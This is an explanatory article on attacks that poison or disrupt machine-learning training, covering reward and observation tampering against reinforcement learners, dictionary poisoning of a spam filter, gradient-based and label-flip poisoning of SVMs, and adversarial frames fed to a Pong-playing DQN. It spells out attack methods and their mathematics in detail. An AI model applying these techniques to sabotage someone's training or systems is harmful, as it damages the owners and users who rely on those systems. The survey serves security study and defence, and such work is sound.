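# Denial-of-service attacks that stop reinforcement learning from converging during training

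## What it means to stop a reinforcement learner from learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. Engineers use it to train game players, robots, driving systems and language models. A denial-of-service attack on this training tampers with what the agent observes, what rewards it receives or when they arrive, so that training ends without a usable agent. The name comes from computer security, where denial of service means making a system unavailable to its users. A web server under such an attack visibly stops responding, but some of the ways a learner can fail leave the training run looking healthy.

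### The training loop

At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board or a picture on a game screen. It chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. An episode runs from a starting state to an end, such as the end of a game. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

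G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99 in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

This arrangement gives an attacker two openings that ordinary supervised learning does not. First, the agent learns only from the reward, without being given correct answers, and the reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Second, the agent gathers its own training data, because its policy determines which states it visits. Corrupting what it learns early in training therefore changes the data it collects later. Tampering is also harder to spot, because the data would shift during normal exploration anyway.

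### Q-learning, one step at a time

Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, to keep exploring. After each step it corrects one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence, and the learning rate η sets how much of that gap the update closes.

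*Reinforcement Learning* applies the rule to a corridor of three squares. Leaving by the bottom end gives a reward of 1, and leaving by the top gives 0. All estimates start at 0, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1. The first time the agent leaves by the bottom, the estimate for that action becomes 0 + 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. In the next episode, the agent steps down from the middle square and receives no reward, but the best estimate in the square it reaches is now 1, so the estimate for the step becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One episode later, the estimate for stepping down from the top square becomes 0.81, as the effect of the reward spreads backwards one square at a time.

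Now suppose an attacker flips the sign of the first reward. The estimate for leaving by the bottom becomes −1. The best estimate in that square is then 0, for stepping back up, so the estimates for the middle square don't change. The agent also avoids the only exit that gives a reward, so it will correct the error only when a random exploratory move takes it through that exit again. At η = 1, a single unaltered reward would then correct the estimate completely. A lower learning rate reduces the effect of each false reward, but it also slows the correction.

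Q-learning that stores its value estimates in a table provably converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. This guarantee offers little protection against an attacker. Behzadan and Munir (2018) point out in *The Faults in Our π*s* that a corrupted reward signal gives the agent a different decision problem, with the same states and actions but another reward function. If the corruption is consistent, the guarantee applies to that problem, and the agent converges to the best policy for the corrupted rewards.

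### Deep Q-networks and policy gradients

A table cannot hold an entry for every possible screen of a video game, so the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) uses a neural network to produce the estimates. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

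The DQN stores each step in a replay memory, as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and trains on small batches drawn from it at random. Mnih and colleagues had two concerns about learning from consecutive frames. Neighbouring frames are strongly correlated, which makes learning inefficient. The network's current choices also affect its next training data, so if it rates moving left as the best action, most of that data will come from the left-hand side of the screen. They warned that this feedback loop could cause the network's parameters to "get stuck in a poor local minimum, or even diverge catastrophically". Sampling at random from a long stretch of past behaviour weakens the loop. The 2015 version of the DQN added a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that computes the targets and is refreshed only at intervals. Without it, every update to the network also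 changes the target of the next update.

The replay memory hinders an attacker by mixing false records with honest ones, but it also helps by letting a single false record enter many updates. Mnih and colleagues trained for 10 million frames with a memory of the most recent million, so a poisoned record would have stayed available for about a tenth of the run. They also set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. This would limit the size of a reward forged before that step, but it would not correct a flipped sign.

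A learner of this type can diverge with no attacker present, so an investigator has to rule this out before blaming an attack. Training can become unstable whenever an algorithm combines three things: an approximate value function such as a neural network, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one it is learning about. The DQN has all three. The standard demonstration, Baird's counterexample, has seven states, two actions and a reward of zero everywhere. The correct value of every state is therefore zero, and the approximator can represent that exactly, yet its parameters grow without limit.

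Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent collects a batch of experience, then changes the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Many versions also learn to estimate the expected return from each state, and reinforce an action according to how far its return exceeded that estimate. The agent then typically discards the batch and collects another with the new policy. A false reward is therefore used in fewer updates than it would be if it were stored in a replay memory, though the policy it helped to shape collects the next batch.

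### Availability attacks and their neighbours

Security researchers classify attacks by what they damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an availability attack as one that disrupts timely and reliable access to a system's services, and an integrity attack as one that makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. Poisoning, which corrupts the data or signals a system learns from, can do either. Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance until the model is useless. A 2012 availability poisoning attack on support vector machines, a type of classifier, inspired the first poisoning attack on reinforcement learning in 2017.

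An availability attack on a reinforcement learner aims to make the learner useless, without seeking any particular wrong behaviour. Targeted poisoning and backdoors need training to succeed nearly everywhere, or nobody will deploy the result. In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe a car that drives well but always leaves roundabouts wrongly (targeted poisoning), and one that behaves normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker (a backdoor). Attacks on a finished policy disturb the agent's inputs or surroundings while it works but leave what it has learned intact, so good behaviour can return once the disturbance stops, whereas an agent with a ruined policy needs retraining.

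Authors disagree mainly about how to classify attacks that force the agent to learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. Demontis and colleagues count these as availability violations, along with attacks that only prevent the agent from learning the intended policy. Their example is a car whose poisoned rewards teach it to drive on the left in a country where traffic drives on the right. Behzadan and Munir place the learning of incorrect policies under integrity and list "denying convergence" during training under availability. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses "denial of service" only for attacks that simply degrade performance, during training or afterwards, and treats imposing a policy as a separate objective.

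The definition greatly affects how many attacks the subject covers. Demontis and colleagues catalogue roughly fifty attacks, of which nine impose a chosen policy during training and only one is an untargeted attack on learning. A reasonable case for the broader definition is that an attacker who wants a useless agent may find it easiest to teach the agent a very bad policy, so the chosen policy is only a means of denying service. This case is weaker when the attacker profits from the particular behaviour, as when a trading agent learns to buy the attacker's shares.

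### Where an attacker gets in

Each part of the training loop offers an entry point:

- Observations: the attacker alters what the agent perceives, for instance by blinding a vehicle's cameras with a laser.
- Actions: the attacker interferes with the motors or other actuators, so that the agent records the result of one action under the name of another.
- Rewards: the attacker changes the number itself or the measurement behind it. If a car's reward depends on its distance from a destination, a false GPS signal is enough.
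- Environment dynamics: the attacker changes how the world responds, by moving obstacles or by controlling another agent in the same environment.
- Timing: the attacker holds a genuine reward back. Since the learner files each reward with a state and an action, a late one can end up credited to the wrong action.

An intruder with access to the training computer can skip all of these and edit the replay memory or the training code. Nodari considers such access hard to obtain because organisations usually train agents in isolated environments behind several layers of defence. He therefore studies only attacks on agents already in use. His objection is weaker when the observations or rewards come from outside the protected environment, as the GPS signal does.

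Researchers also state what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the learner, including its algorithm and network weights. This is rarely realistic, but it shows how bad the damage could get. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere between. Attackers with incomplete knowledge often train a substitute agent, work out the attack on it, and transfer the attack to the victim. Some published attacks rely on demanding assumptions. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises an earlier attack for requiring the learner's update rule, more computing power than the learner used, and access to a whole training batch before altering any of it. The last requirement makes the attack impossible against an agent that updates after every step, because the attacker cannot change data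 the agent has already learned from.

The attack budget limits how much the attacker may change, or how often. Behzadan and Munir give the examples of limiting the number of altered pixels per image and limiting how often an image is altered. A budget can also restrict the attacker to part of each episode. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) studied agents that defend a computer network and let the attacker poison only the first three steps of every training episode. The attacks were weaker under this limit but still worked. Results obtained under different budgets are hard to compare, and an attack that can falsify every reward mostly shows how the learner behaves without any reliable information.

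### Four ways to fail

Papers on these attacks often describe any serious damage to training as "preventing convergence". The phrase covers at least four outcomes, including one in which the learner does converge. Telling them apart requires both the rewards recorded in training and the true return, which is what the agent would earn under the untampered rewards. The three-square corridor is small enough to construct each outcome by hand.

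The mildest form is delay, where the agent reaches a good policy, but later than it would have without the attack. If an attacker erases every reward for the first hundred episodes and then stops, all the agent's estimates are still 0, and learning starts normally at episode 101.

In a plateau, the true return stays low despite further training. For example, if the attacker permanently erases the rewards, the agent has no reason to prefer one direction to another and wanders at random. Starting from the top square, it leaves by the rewarded exit one time in four, no matter how long it trains.

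Convergence to a bad policy looks quite different in the agent's estimates and recorded rewards. If the attacker moves the recorded reward to the top exit, the estimates settle and the agent leaves by the top at once. From the top square it records a return of 1, although its true return is zero. The best policy could get only 0.81 from there under the true rewards, so someone who watched only the recorded rewards would conclude that training had gone unusually well.

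Finally, the estimates may never settle. An attacker who moves the reward from one exit to the other every few hundred episodes can keep a learner with a constant learning rate reversing its policy indefinitely. With a neural network, the estimates may also grow without bound, as they do in Baird's example. The true return in such a run can swing between good and terrible, so the result depends partly on when training stops.

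The line between a delay and a plateau depends on how long the experimenters are willing to wait. If an agent would have recovered after 20 million steps but a team can train for only 10 million, then for that team the agent did not learn. An experiment that ends while the true return is still low cannot show whether the attack caused a delay or a plateau, unless the experimenters extend the run or can show from the learning rule that the agent cannot recover.

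## Poisoned training data for support vector machines

Security researchers described denial-of-service attacks on learning systems about a decade before the first poisoning attack on a reinforcement learner. Their examples were spam filters and network intrusion detectors, which retrain regularly on data that anyone can send them.

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks along three axes. The first separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only probe the trained system. The second separates targeted attacks, which aim at one or a few inputs, from indiscriminate attacks, which seek any error from a broad class. The third separates integrity attacks, which get an intrusion past the detector, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors of every kind that the system becomes unusable.

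*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) kept the 2006 axes but tied availability more closely to false positives, the harmless inputs that a filter wrongly blocks. Its example is a merchant who wants a competitor's sales traffic blocked as an intrusion. That definition suits a filter, but the 2006 one transfers more easily to a reinforcement learner, which can become unusable even though it has no false positives.

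In this scheme, an availability attack can also be targeted, for instance at a single company's email. Later papers mostly don't describe availability attacks as targeted. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" as names for the same category.

### A spam filter poisoned with a dictionary

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried an indiscriminate availability attack on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns by counting. For each word it computes a raw spam score:

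score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the fraction of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and h is the same fraction for legitimate messages. The filter smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The victim correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter, which then counts those words as evidence of spam. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. After 101 attack emails containing the word, its raw score rises from 0 to 0.83. A more common word, found in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages, rises only from 0.09 to 0.23, so the attack works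 mainly through the rarer words.

With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The emails contained the 90,000 most common words from a collection of Usenet postings. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. Attack emails that used a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because the dictionary lacked the slang and misspellings of real mail.

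The attacker controlled only 1% of the messages but most of the text. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 such emails hold about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. The attacker therefore wrote more than four fifths of the words in the filter's training data. Emails that long are also conspicuous, and a check that measured each message's effect on accuracy before training caught all of them.

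SpamBayes's training procedure worked normally throughout. It only counts words, so it doesn't run a search that could fail to converge. A support vector machine is trained by searching for a solution, so it is a better test of whether poisoned data can prevent convergence.

### How a support vector machine learns

A support vector machine (SVM) learns to separate two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. In its simplest form it computes a score

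f(x) = w · x + b

and predicts the class from the sign. The inputs with a score of zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. Many boundaries may separate the same training examples. The SVM picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example, because a wide margin generally reduces errors on new data.

Real classes overlap, so an SVM usually has to tolerate some violations of the margin. It charges for them with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). The loss is zero for an example on the correct side with room to spare, and it grows in proportion as the example moves into the margin and across the boundary. Training minimises

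½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The first term favours a wide margin, the second adds up the violations, and the constant C sets their relative weight. This objective is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

The solution depends on few of the training examples. The vector w is a weighted sum of them, w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where each weight αᵢ is from 0 to C. Examples beyond the margin have a weight of 0, and deleting them would not move the boundary. Examples exactly on the margin, called margin support vectors, usually have weights strictly between 0 and C. Examples that violate the margin have the full weight C. A poisoned example therefore has no effect unless it lies on the margin or violates it.

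Suppose an SVM is trained on two genuine examples on a line, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at +1, with C large enough that it allows no training errors. Its decision boundary is at 0. An attacker then adds a poisoned example labelled negative at position p. If p is below −1, the boundary stays at 0. If p is between −1 and 1, the poisoned example becomes the negative example nearest the positive one, and the boundary moves to the midpoint between p and 1. With p = 0.6, the boundary is at 0.8, and the SVM misclassifies every positive input between 0 and 0.8.

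The boundary also moves by 0.05 for each shift of 0.1 in the false example, and an attacker can calculate this without retraining the model.

### Steering one poisoned example

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, extended this kind of prediction to any number of examples and dimensions. Their attacker adds one example x_c with a fixed label y_c and looks for the position that does the most harm. The measure of harm is the hinge loss on a separate validation set of m examples:

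L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)), for k = 1, …, m

Here f is the SVM trained on the clean data plus x_c. The attacker tries to raise the same loss that the learner tries to lower, but on a separate validation set, because the attacker wants the SVM to fail on new inputs and failure on the training set would not predict that well.

The difficulty is that f changes whenever x_c moves. Trying out positions one by one, with a freshly trained SVM for each, would be hopeless for an image with hundreds of pixels. Biggio and colleagues instead used the conditions that any trained SVM must satisfy. Write gᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) − 1 for the amount by which example i clears the margin. At the optimum:

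- gᵢ > 0 for examples beyond the margin, which have weight 0
- gᵢ = 0 for margin support vectors
- gᵢ < 0 for examples that violate the margin, which have weight C
- Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0, so the weights of the two classes balance

Now move the poisoned example very slightly and require the SVM to stay optimal. The examples beyond the margin keep their weight of 0, and the violators keep theirs at C. Only the weights of the margin support vectors and the offset b can adjust, and they must do so in a way that keeps every margin support vector exactly on the margin. This gives a set of linear equations:

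Q_ss ∂α/∂x_c + y_s ∂b/∂x_c = −α_c ∂Q_sc/∂x_c

y_s · ∂α/∂x_c = 0

Q_ss holds the products yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ) for all pairs of margin support vectors, and Q_sc holds the same products between those vectors and the poisoned example. The right-hand side of the upper equation is the disturbance the move causes, and the left-hand side is the adjustment that cancels it. There are as many equations as unknowns, so the attacker can solve for the whole SVM's response at once.

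The effect on validation example k then follows from the product rule:

∂gₖ/∂x_c = Q_ks ∂α/∂x_c + α_c ∂Q_kc/∂x_c + yₖ ∂b/∂x_c

The support vectors' weights change, the poisoned example pulls in a new direction, and the offset shifts. The direction in which L rises fastest is the sum of these effects over the validation examples that currently have a loss, with the sign reversed.

The attack is gradient ascent, a repeated small step uphill:

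1. Copy an example from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Train the SVM with this example included.
3. Compute the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest.
4. Move the example a small fixed distance that way.
5. Update the SVM to its new exact optimum, and repeat from step 3 until the loss stops rising.

The steps must be small because the equations hold only while no example moves from one group to another, such as from the margin to beyond it. Every term in the response contains α_c, the weight of the poisoned example. If that example moves beyond the margin, its weight and the gradient both become 0, and the attack stops making progress. In the two-point example, this happens when p is below −1. The loss surface has many local maxima, so the one the search finds depends on where it starts.

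An SVM can also draw curved boundaries by replacing the product xᵢ · xⱼ with a kernel, a function that acts as a product in some larger space of features. Earlier attacks on kernel-based learners built their poisoned point in the feature space, which left the attacker with no practical way to find a real input that would produce it. The 2012 method needs only the derivative of the kernel with respect to x_c, so the attacker can work directly on pixels. This derivative is xᵢ for the linear kernel. For the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures how close two inputs are, it is proportional to K(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c).

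With a linear kernel, a poisoned example shifts the boundary more the farther away it is, so the validation loss has no upper limit. Biggio and colleagues therefore had to confine the example to a box. In a two-dimensional test with 25 training examples per class, the search ended in a corner of the box.

### The digit experiments

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs, with C = 1, to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training examples, the attacker had 500 validation examples, and the test set held about 2,000 images per digit. In the runs they display, adding one poisoned example raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

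The final poisoned images look like blends of the two digits. The lower stroke of the 7 straightened towards a 1, and the lower part of the 9 grew rounder, like an 8. Each attack began with an ordinary image under the wrong label, so the error at the first step is what a single random label flip would have caused. Optimising the image raised the error much further, so most of the harm came from the changes to the image rather than the false label alone.

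The single-example result depends on a favourable starting image and a very small training set. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain that each displayed attack was the best of five attempts from different starting images. When they averaged over many runs without selecting the best starting images, the attacker needed 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error, which is still a small share. They attribute the wide variation between runs to the small data sets.

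Whether 15–20% error amounts to denial of service depends on what the classifier is used for. Guessing on a balanced two-class problem gives 50% error, so the poisoned SVM still does much better than chance. A post office would probably stop using it to read addresses, but someone sorting a photo archive might not notice the errors.

The attacker in these experiments also knew the complete training set. Biggio and colleagues call this generally unrealistic but defend it as a way to measure the worst case. They suggest that a real attacker could collect similar data and use it to design the attack, but in 2014 they still listed testing this as future work. The attacker must also control the label of the poisoned example. The spam attack avoided this requirement because its emails really were spam, so the victim labelled them correctly. An attacker who needs a distorted 7 to enter the training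 set as a 1 has to deceive or bypass whoever labels the data.

### What fails, and what doesn't

Surveys sometimes describe this kind of poisoning as interference with training. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, write that the attacker's main goal is to disrupt training so that performance falls. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, say that malicious samples may slow learning or harm the learned model. These descriptions could easily lead a reader to say that the 2012 attack stops an SVM from converging.

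Poisoning a support vector machine's training data does not stop training from converging. Adding an example changes the numbers in the training problem but leaves it convex, so the solver still reaches an optimum. The attack depends on this, because its equations describe how one exact optimum turns into the next and would not apply to a solver that had stopped halfway. The solver returns the correct answer for the poisoned data, and the classifier fails because that answer is bad for the real task.

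This corresponds to convergence on a bad policy, one of the four outcomes that can follow an attack on a reinforcement learner. It also means that a check on the solver would find nothing wrong. Kumar and Mehta's remark about slower learning may well hold for other systems. They cite an attack on automatic computer-worm detectors in which the attacker's samples prevented or severely delayed the generation of good classifiers. But the SVM experiments measured classification error and give no reason to think that training took longer.

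### Flipping labels

An attacker who can't insert new examples may still be able to corrupt the labels of existing ones, for instance by working as a paid annotator. In 2012 Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, asked which labels to flip for the greatest harm. Their formulation has two levels:

maximise over flips: the loss on test data of the classifier f

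subject to: f is the best classifier for the flipped training set, and the flips cost no more than the budget

Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation appears in the constraints of another. Xiao and colleagues state that the defender always finds the optimal classifier for whatever training set it receives. The 2012 attack of Biggio and colleagues has the same structure, but its attacker moves one example continuously and can follow a gradient, whereas a label is either flipped or left alone.

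Choosing which labels to flip is hard because the flips interact. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to pick 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao and colleagues abandoned an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their approximate method, ALFA, looks for a set of labels that the original classifier fits badly but the newly trained classifier fits well. It alternates between fitting the classifier and choosing the labels, and it takes about three seconds on 300 examples.

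The first test used artificial data with 100 training examples, and the attacker flipped the labels of 20. In the table, "furthest-first" means flipping the labels of the examples furthest from the original boundary.

| Data and kernel | No flips | Random flips | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pattern, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight pattern, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
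| Curved pattern, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved pattern, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels at random had practically no effect on the linear SVM on the straight pattern, but flipping the same number of labels chosen by an attacker raised its error twelvefold. A learner's tolerance of random noise is therefore poor evidence that it would survive an attack, including in tests that add noise to simulate an attacker. Xiao and colleagues also tried an SVM designed to withstand wrong labels, from *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011). It coped with random flips but still performed badly under ALFA.

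On ten real data sets, they measured how many labels an attacker had to flip to reach 50% error, the same as random guessing. With the RBF kernel and 200 training examples from a DNA data set, ALFA had to flip 17% of the labels, compared with 41% for random flipping. The advantage was much smaller with a linear kernel, where the simple furthest-first rule often did as well. With RBF kernels, the share of labels that had to be flipped also tended to grow with the training set, rising on the DNA data from 11.6% of 100 examples to 19.2% of 300. Experiments on a few hundred examples may therefore exaggerate how fragile these SVMs would be with training sets of realistic size.

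For an attacker who wants to make a two-class classifier useless, the most damaging result is one whose answers have nothing to do with the truth. On some data sets, the furthest-first rule pushed the error well past 50%. A classifier that is wrong 70% of the time becomes 70% accurate if its owner reverses every answer, so the extra label flips gave information back to the defender. ALFA tended to hold the error at 50%.

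Label flipping is still the usual way to study untargeted damage. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2014) added further approximate methods to the work on SVMs, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses flipped labels as its test of general degradation.

### Poisoning neural networks

The SVM attack works by differentiating a short list of conditions that hold at an exact optimum. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its loss surface has many local minima and training usually stops at a point that depends on the starting weights and the order of the data. An attacker therefore has to account for the training process.

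One approach runs the learning procedure backwards to compute how each step depended on the poisoned example. Ramirez and colleagues describe a method of this kind that worked on digit recognition, spam and malware, but it built poisoned examples one at a time and needed a lot of computing. Another approach, which they report was up to 239 times faster, trains a second network to produce the poisoned examples. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) models the problem as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as it can. The attacker leads by adding a small number of examples, and the network follows by training on them. The attacker uses gradient methods to anticipate this response.

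In a separate line of work, the attacker alters existing training images by amounts too small to see. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) formally defines an availability attack in this setting as one where a network that achieves a low loss on the altered data must have a high loss on the real data. As with the SVM, the definition assumes that training succeeds.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, attacked the training process more directly. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that receives negative input from every training example always outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. Engineers call this a "dying" neuron. An attack that could cause this widely would come closer to preventing learning than any attack in the SVM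 work.

Their simplest attack changes only the order of the training data. At each step, it picks the example that would most reduce the sum of the weights in a chosen layer when trained on, which should push the units towards negative inputs. With 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images reordered, test accuracy after five passes through the data was 95.04% instead of 95.93%, a drop too small to count as a denial of service.

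Adding images had a larger effect. Li and colleagues generated synthetic images that would produce chosen weight updates in an already damaged network. They then mixed 200 of these images, all labelled as the same digit, into the training set of a fresh network. In most cases, accuracy after five passes was about 86–88%, compared with 96% for clean training. The poisoned images made up 0.33% of the data, and the attack worked even though the victim shuffled the data.

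The results fit a delay in learning about as well as they fit a plateau. Some of the poisoned networks recovered within the five passes. In one case accuracy stayed at 86–87% for four passes and then jumped to 94–95% in the last. Oddly, 2,000 poisoned images spread over all ten digits left accuracy close to normal by the end, although 200 of a single digit usually did not. Li and colleagues ran each condition once and say that the remaining networks might have recovered with more training. Accuracy alone also can't show how many neurons died.

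Untargeted poisoning with small budgets therefore does real damage to neural networks, but in this recent example it fell well short of making a digit classifier useless. Targeted attacks often achieve their narrower aim with smaller budgets. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that flipping 48 labels, half a per cent of the training set, made a vehicle classifier misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data. An attacker who wants the whole classifier to fail can't conceal the damage by targeting a rare class, because the attack has to lower overall accuracy.

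### From classifiers to reinforcement learners

The structure of the problem carries over to reinforcement learning almost unchanged. The attacker chooses a set of alterations δ to the observations, rewards or timing, and training produces a policy π:

minimise over δ: the true return of π

subject to: π is the result of training under δ, and δ stays within the attack budget

As with the SVM, the attacker has to predict how the learner will respond, and the learner may respond exactly as its designers intended. It probably also matters here whether the corruption is random or chosen. A Q-learning agent that copes with occasional random errors in its rewards may still fail if an attacker chooses which rewards to falsify.

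The inner problem is much harder in reinforcement learning, though. Biggio and colleagues had a fixed training set, so they could move the poisoned digit, update the SVM, check the damage and move the digit again before the victim saw anything. A reinforcement learner's data doesn't exist until the agent acts, so the attacker usually has to choose each alteration as the experience arrives.

SVM training also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. When the attacker alters the poisoned digit, the other 100 images stay the same, so a single set of linear equations can capture the SVM's whole response. In reinforcement learning, a false reward also changes the data the agent collects later, and the equations would have to include that entire chain of effects.

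A deep Q-network may diverge even without an attacker, so it does not give the attacker an exact optimum to start from. To measure the effect of one false reward, the attacker would have to train the agent several times with it and several times without it, because random exploration makes even identical set-ups turn out differently.

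## False observations fed to game-playing agents

Attackers of support vector machines could calculate how training would respond to a poisoned example, but nobody can do this for a deep Q-network. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, avoided this problem by attacking the network in its current state. Their attacker alters a game frame just enough to make the network choose a wrong move, lets the agent learn from the result, and then recalculates the alteration for the next frame.

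### Changing the picture but not the score

The attacker sits between the game and the agent and can change pixels before the agent receives them, but cannot reach the score, the agent's program or its weights. Behzadan and Munir suggest that outside video games, an attacker could rearrange objects or light up parts of a scene with a laser pointer. An attacker could also mislead an agent that defends a computer network by misreporting which machines are compromised. In each case, the attacker has to act before the agent does, by predicting the next observation, working faster than the agent samples its surroundings, or delaying the observation.

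The method uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a neural network gives a different answer. Researchers already knew of them from image classifiers, and knew that an alteration calculated for one network often works on another trained for the same task. A black-box attacker can therefore calculate alterations on a replica of the target. When Behzadan and Munir tested this on two DQNs trained to play Pong, more than 70% of the alterations calculated for one also worked on the other.

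The full attack has five steps:

1. Before the agent starts training, train a separate DQN that earns a reward for losing the game.
2. Set up a replica of the victim's network with random weights.
3. For each new frame, ask the losing DQN which move it would make.
4. Alter the frame until the replica gives that move the highest estimate.
5. Pass the altered frame to the victim, and train the replica on the same experience.

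### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to calculate an alteration is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2014. It needs a loss J that is small when the network strongly favours its current best action y. The attacker computes how J changes with each pixel of the frame x and moves every pixel by the same small amount λ, in whichever direction raises the loss:

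x′ = x + λ sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker needs only one gradient calculation per frame, so the method is fast enough to use during play. This version is untargeted because the attacker pushes the network away from its best action without choosing a replacement.

Such small changes work because there are so many pixels. The Pong agent took in four frames of 80 × 80 pixels, or 25,600 values. Suppose changing any one of these values by 1 would shift the gap between the two best moves by 0.01. If the attacker changes them all by 0.004 in the harmful direction, the gap shifts by 25,600 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 1.02, which is about one point in the game. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the gap by about 0.006.

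Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected a trained Pong agent, while FGSM changes of 0.001 were enough for an effective attack.

### How altered frames spoil the estimates

A DQN updates its estimate of an action's value towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The attack leaves the reward r unchanged but replaces the next state s′ with an altered image.

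Suppose the ball is approaching in Pong and the paddle should go up. On the genuine frame, the network estimates 0.8 for moving up and −0.6 for moving down. On the altered frame, it estimates 0.1 for up and 0.3 for down. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the previous move becomes 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.30 instead of 0.79, so the agent learns to undervalue a good position. It also moves down, misses the ball and loses a point.

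The agent correctly learns from the lost point that moving down was a mistake on that altered frame. But the attacker then calculates a new alteration against the updated network. Correcting the network's estimates for an altered frame also changes its estimates for the genuine one, and vice versa, because the two frames are almost identical and the network uses the same weights for both, whereas a table of estimates would store them in separate entries.

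Some of the lower estimates are accurate in a sense, because a position with the ball approaching is worth less if the attacker is going to spoil the next few moves.

### The first Pong experiment

In Behzadan and Munir's test, an ordinary DQN needed about 1.5 million steps, or 16 hours, to win 51% of its games against a simple computer opponent. After two weeks it was winning more than 80%. The attacked agent soon earned less reward than the ordinary agent and kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

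For this test they replaced FGSM with a slower method, the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which searches for the pixels that most increase the network's output for a chosen action. In preliminary tests, JSMA had always produced the wrong action, while FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 training observations.

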